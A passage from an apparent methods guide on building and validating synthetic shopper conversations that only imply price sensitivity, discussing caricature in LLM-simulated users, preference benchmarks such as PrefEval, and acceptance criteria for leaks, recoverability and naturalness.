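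score = (1 − share the script can settle) × corrected recoverability of the rest.

Here are three invented generators, assuming that readers always get the leaked conversations right:

| Generator | Leaked | Readers correct, all conversations | Readers correct, clean conversations | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often states the level | 40% | 82% | 70% | 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 |
| Avoids the subject of price | 0% | 40% | 40% | 1.00 × 0.10 = 0.10 |
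| Writes from habits | 2% | 66% | 65% | 0.98 × 0.475 = 0.47 |

The first generator looks best on readers' accuracy across all conversations, while the third has the highest combined score. But a fourth generator, whose thrifty shoppers constantly complain about prices, could beat all three.

### Caricature

*The Average Patient* (2026) measured a similar problem in simulated patients with depression. It used the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that rates nine symptoms, such as poor sleep or loss of interest, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Real people with the same total score often have different symptoms. In one experiment, seven models played patients in interviews, using prompts that gave only a severity, such as "moderate". Two other models rated the transcripts. Depending on the model playing the patient, 97.5 to 100% of the patients appeared to have all eight symptoms other than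 suicidal thoughts, compared with 49 to 85% of real respondents with the same totals. Five graduate students who didn't know the prompts also found all eight symptoms in each of the 14 of these interviews that they read.

The simulated patients also seemed more ill than intended. The table shows results from the written questionnaire, which 17 models filled in.

| Severity in the prompt | Range of totals for that severity | Median total |
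|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5–9 | 12 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 17 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | 21 |
| Severe | 20–27 | 25 |

The medians are in the right order, so a correlation would look excellent, but the first three each fall in the next range up. Models may be interpreting "mild" as a diagnosis of mild depression, which usually requires a total of at least 10. But when the prompt mentioned only a mild effect on daily life, totals from the two models tested still exceeded the mild range in 94 to 98% of cases.

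People playing a role don't seem to exaggerate the way the models do. In a study that the paper reanalyses, students pretending to have been injured filled in a questionnaire about post-traumatic symptoms. They answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same total scores. For the 17 models, the figure was at most 37%.

Such patients make a poor test of a diagnostic system. Patients whose prompts gave only a severity had almost every symptom, so a program that reported every symptom as present would have done as well as a real assessment. When the simulated patients were given a real person's symptoms, the same program was right about 81% of the symptoms, while the assessment system was right about 96 to 98%. Similarly, if every thrifty shopper turns down every extra, the tested model doesn't need to track which extras she turned down.

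Using real symptoms also restored half to two thirds of the variation between patients in the interviews. Telling models that people with the same severity differ helped much less, raising the variation on the questionnaire from 16% of the real amount to 29%. For the shopper, this suggests taking habits from real customers' survey answers where possible, instead of inventing typical habits for each level. A real customer at level 7 might refuse every warranty but lack the patience to wait for a sale.

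Generators differ in how much they exaggerate. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated customers in tests of customer-service agents. When the prompt described a customer as "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote, "I'm really upset right now." Instructions about behaviour more than doubled the average length of GPT-5-mini's messages but hardly changed GPT-4o's wording. Removing these instructions raised the agent's average success rate on shop tasks from 61.4% to 68.4%. Switching generators may therefore change the difficulty of the test even if the prompt stays the same.

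To fix this, Zhu and colleagues pair each instruction with examples from a real user's messages. The instruction names the habit and the examples show how strong it should be. A judge model found that simulated users with these profiles matched real ones in 45.3% of comparisons, up from 24.2% without any profile. Zhu and colleagues report that instructions alone can lead to caricature, but they didn't measure how much the examples contribute. There is indirect evidence that the examples help, because the researchers had to remove any that came from the test conversation. Writing style matched 17% of the time in the travel conversations, where 41% of users had lost all their examples, and 30% of the time in the business ones, where 24% had.

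Counting behaviour is a more direct way to detect exaggeration. *Back in Style* (2026) defines simulated users by target rates for eight features of their writing, including questions, hedging and message length, so anyone can check whether a simulated user exceeds them. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compares simulated students with real ones, who expressed doubt in 33.7% of their messages and made mistakes in 9.7%. Adjusting the simulator to sound more like a user made its writing style more realistic, but a strong adjustment made the simulated students more confused than real ones. For the shopper, the obvious things to count are mentions of price, refusals of extras and questions about discounts, ideally compared with logs from a real shop.

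Asking people whether a conversation is real won't detect this kind of fault, because each exaggerated shopper may be plausible on its own. Peng and colleagues' annotators correctly told real dialogues from synthetic ones 52.2% of the time, barely better than chance, but each dialogue had only 25 to 35 tokens. *AgentDoxx* (2026), which generated interviews to study privacy, ran a similar test with full interviews. People were right 49.3% of the time and labelled 70% of the synthetic interviews as real.

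Asking for reasons is more useful. When users played by Gemini and Doubao models were judged non-human in *TRACER* (2026), the reasons included information overload (78 to 87%) and mechanical patterns (up to 82%). Excessive politeness accounted for at most 14%. Reviewers of the shopper data set could look for the same faults.

### Real people do state numbers

A reasonable objection to this filtering is that people do tell shops their budgets, and some would give a rating if asked, so a data set without any numbers would be unrealistic. A model that does well on it might still ignore a customer who says exactly what she wants.

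Leaving budgets in the text partly answers this objection. But a generator's unfiltered output is a poor guide to how often people state such details. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers put more specific information into each message than real customers do.

The best answer is to keep stated preferences but score them separately. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, did this in a benchmark called PrefEval. It contains 1,000 preferences, each paired with a question that a standard answer would get wrong. A user who dislikes jazz, for example, might ask what to do in New Orleans. Each preference comes in three forms:

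- **Explicit:** the user states it in one sentence.
- **Choice-based:** the assistant offers several options, and the user reveals the preference by accepting or rejecting some of them.
- **Persona-driven:** the user reveals it in a single sentence of a conversation of four to eight turns about something else.

The question stays the same, so a difference in scores comes from the form. In results published in early 2025, the six models compared did worse on the two implicit forms. The Claude and Llama models did worse on the persona-driven form and the Mistral models on the choice-based one, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

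Newer models also often miss implied preferences. On *PersonaMem-v2*, from December 2025, leading models were right less than half the time on average, even when a preference fitted a stereotype.

A stated preference can also be a fair test of memory. Without a reminder to consider the user's preferences, most of the 2024 models that Zhao and colleagues tested followed a stated preference less than 10% of the time after ten turns of unrelated conversation. Such a test measures whether a model remembers and uses what a customer told it. Testing whether the model can infer what she didn't say requires a dialogue that only implies the preference.

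Whether a preference counts as explicit or implicit has to depend on the text, not on what the builder intended. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) argues that PrefEval's persona-driven form is close to an explicit mention within a longer conversation. The paper's own benchmark separates such mentions from preferences that users imply through rhetorical questions, contrasts or emotional reactions, and from preferences that develop through experiences over several sessions. By that standard, some of PrefEval's implicit scores may measure how well a model finds a stated preference.

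For the shopper, a builder can copy each conversation and add the rating to the copy, preferably as the answer to a question from the assistant. The recoverability test already needs these copies. The builder then scores the tested model on both versions, and the gap between the scores shows how much the model depends on an explicit rating.

### Acceptance criteria for the shopper data set

These criteria apply to 1,000 conversations in which the shopper only implies her price sensitivity. The thresholds for leaks and the matching script follow from the sample sizes. The thresholds for recoverability and naturalness are judgements, as no published standard sets them.

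| Criterion | Measurement | Accept if |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rate | Repair the leaks that a text search finds, then read 300 random conversations | None of the 300 leaks, so the true rate is probably below 1% |
| Matching-script score | Run the script on all 1,000 conversations, with ten possible levels | It is right 8 to 12% of the time, as expected from guessing |
| Recoverability | Two models from different developers guess the band for every conversation, and people do so for 200 | Models and people are each right 55 to 85% of the time, with at least 45% in every band and an average error below one level at each level |
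| Naturalness | People make 300 judgements on a mix of real and synthetic conversations, and a program counts price-related behaviour in both | People are right 44 to 56% of the time, and no behaviour is more than twice as common as in the real conversations |

The recoverability criterion has an upper limit because near-perfect guesses suggest caricature, or leaks that the other checks missed. A better limit would come from testing readers on real customers who have rated their own price sensitivity. If readers place only 50% of those customers in the right band but 80% of the synthetic shoppers, the synthetic shoppers are too easy to read, and the builder should lower both thresholds.

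An empty conversation can meet the first two criteria, and a caricature can meet the first three, so the data set has to meet all four at once. Fixing the text to meet one criterion can make it fail another, so the final text has to go through every check again.

If recoverability is too low, it is safer to revise the habits or the prompt and generate the whole band again than to drop the conversations that readers got wrong. Dropping them, like applying a strict quality check, would favour the conversations that come closest to stating the level.
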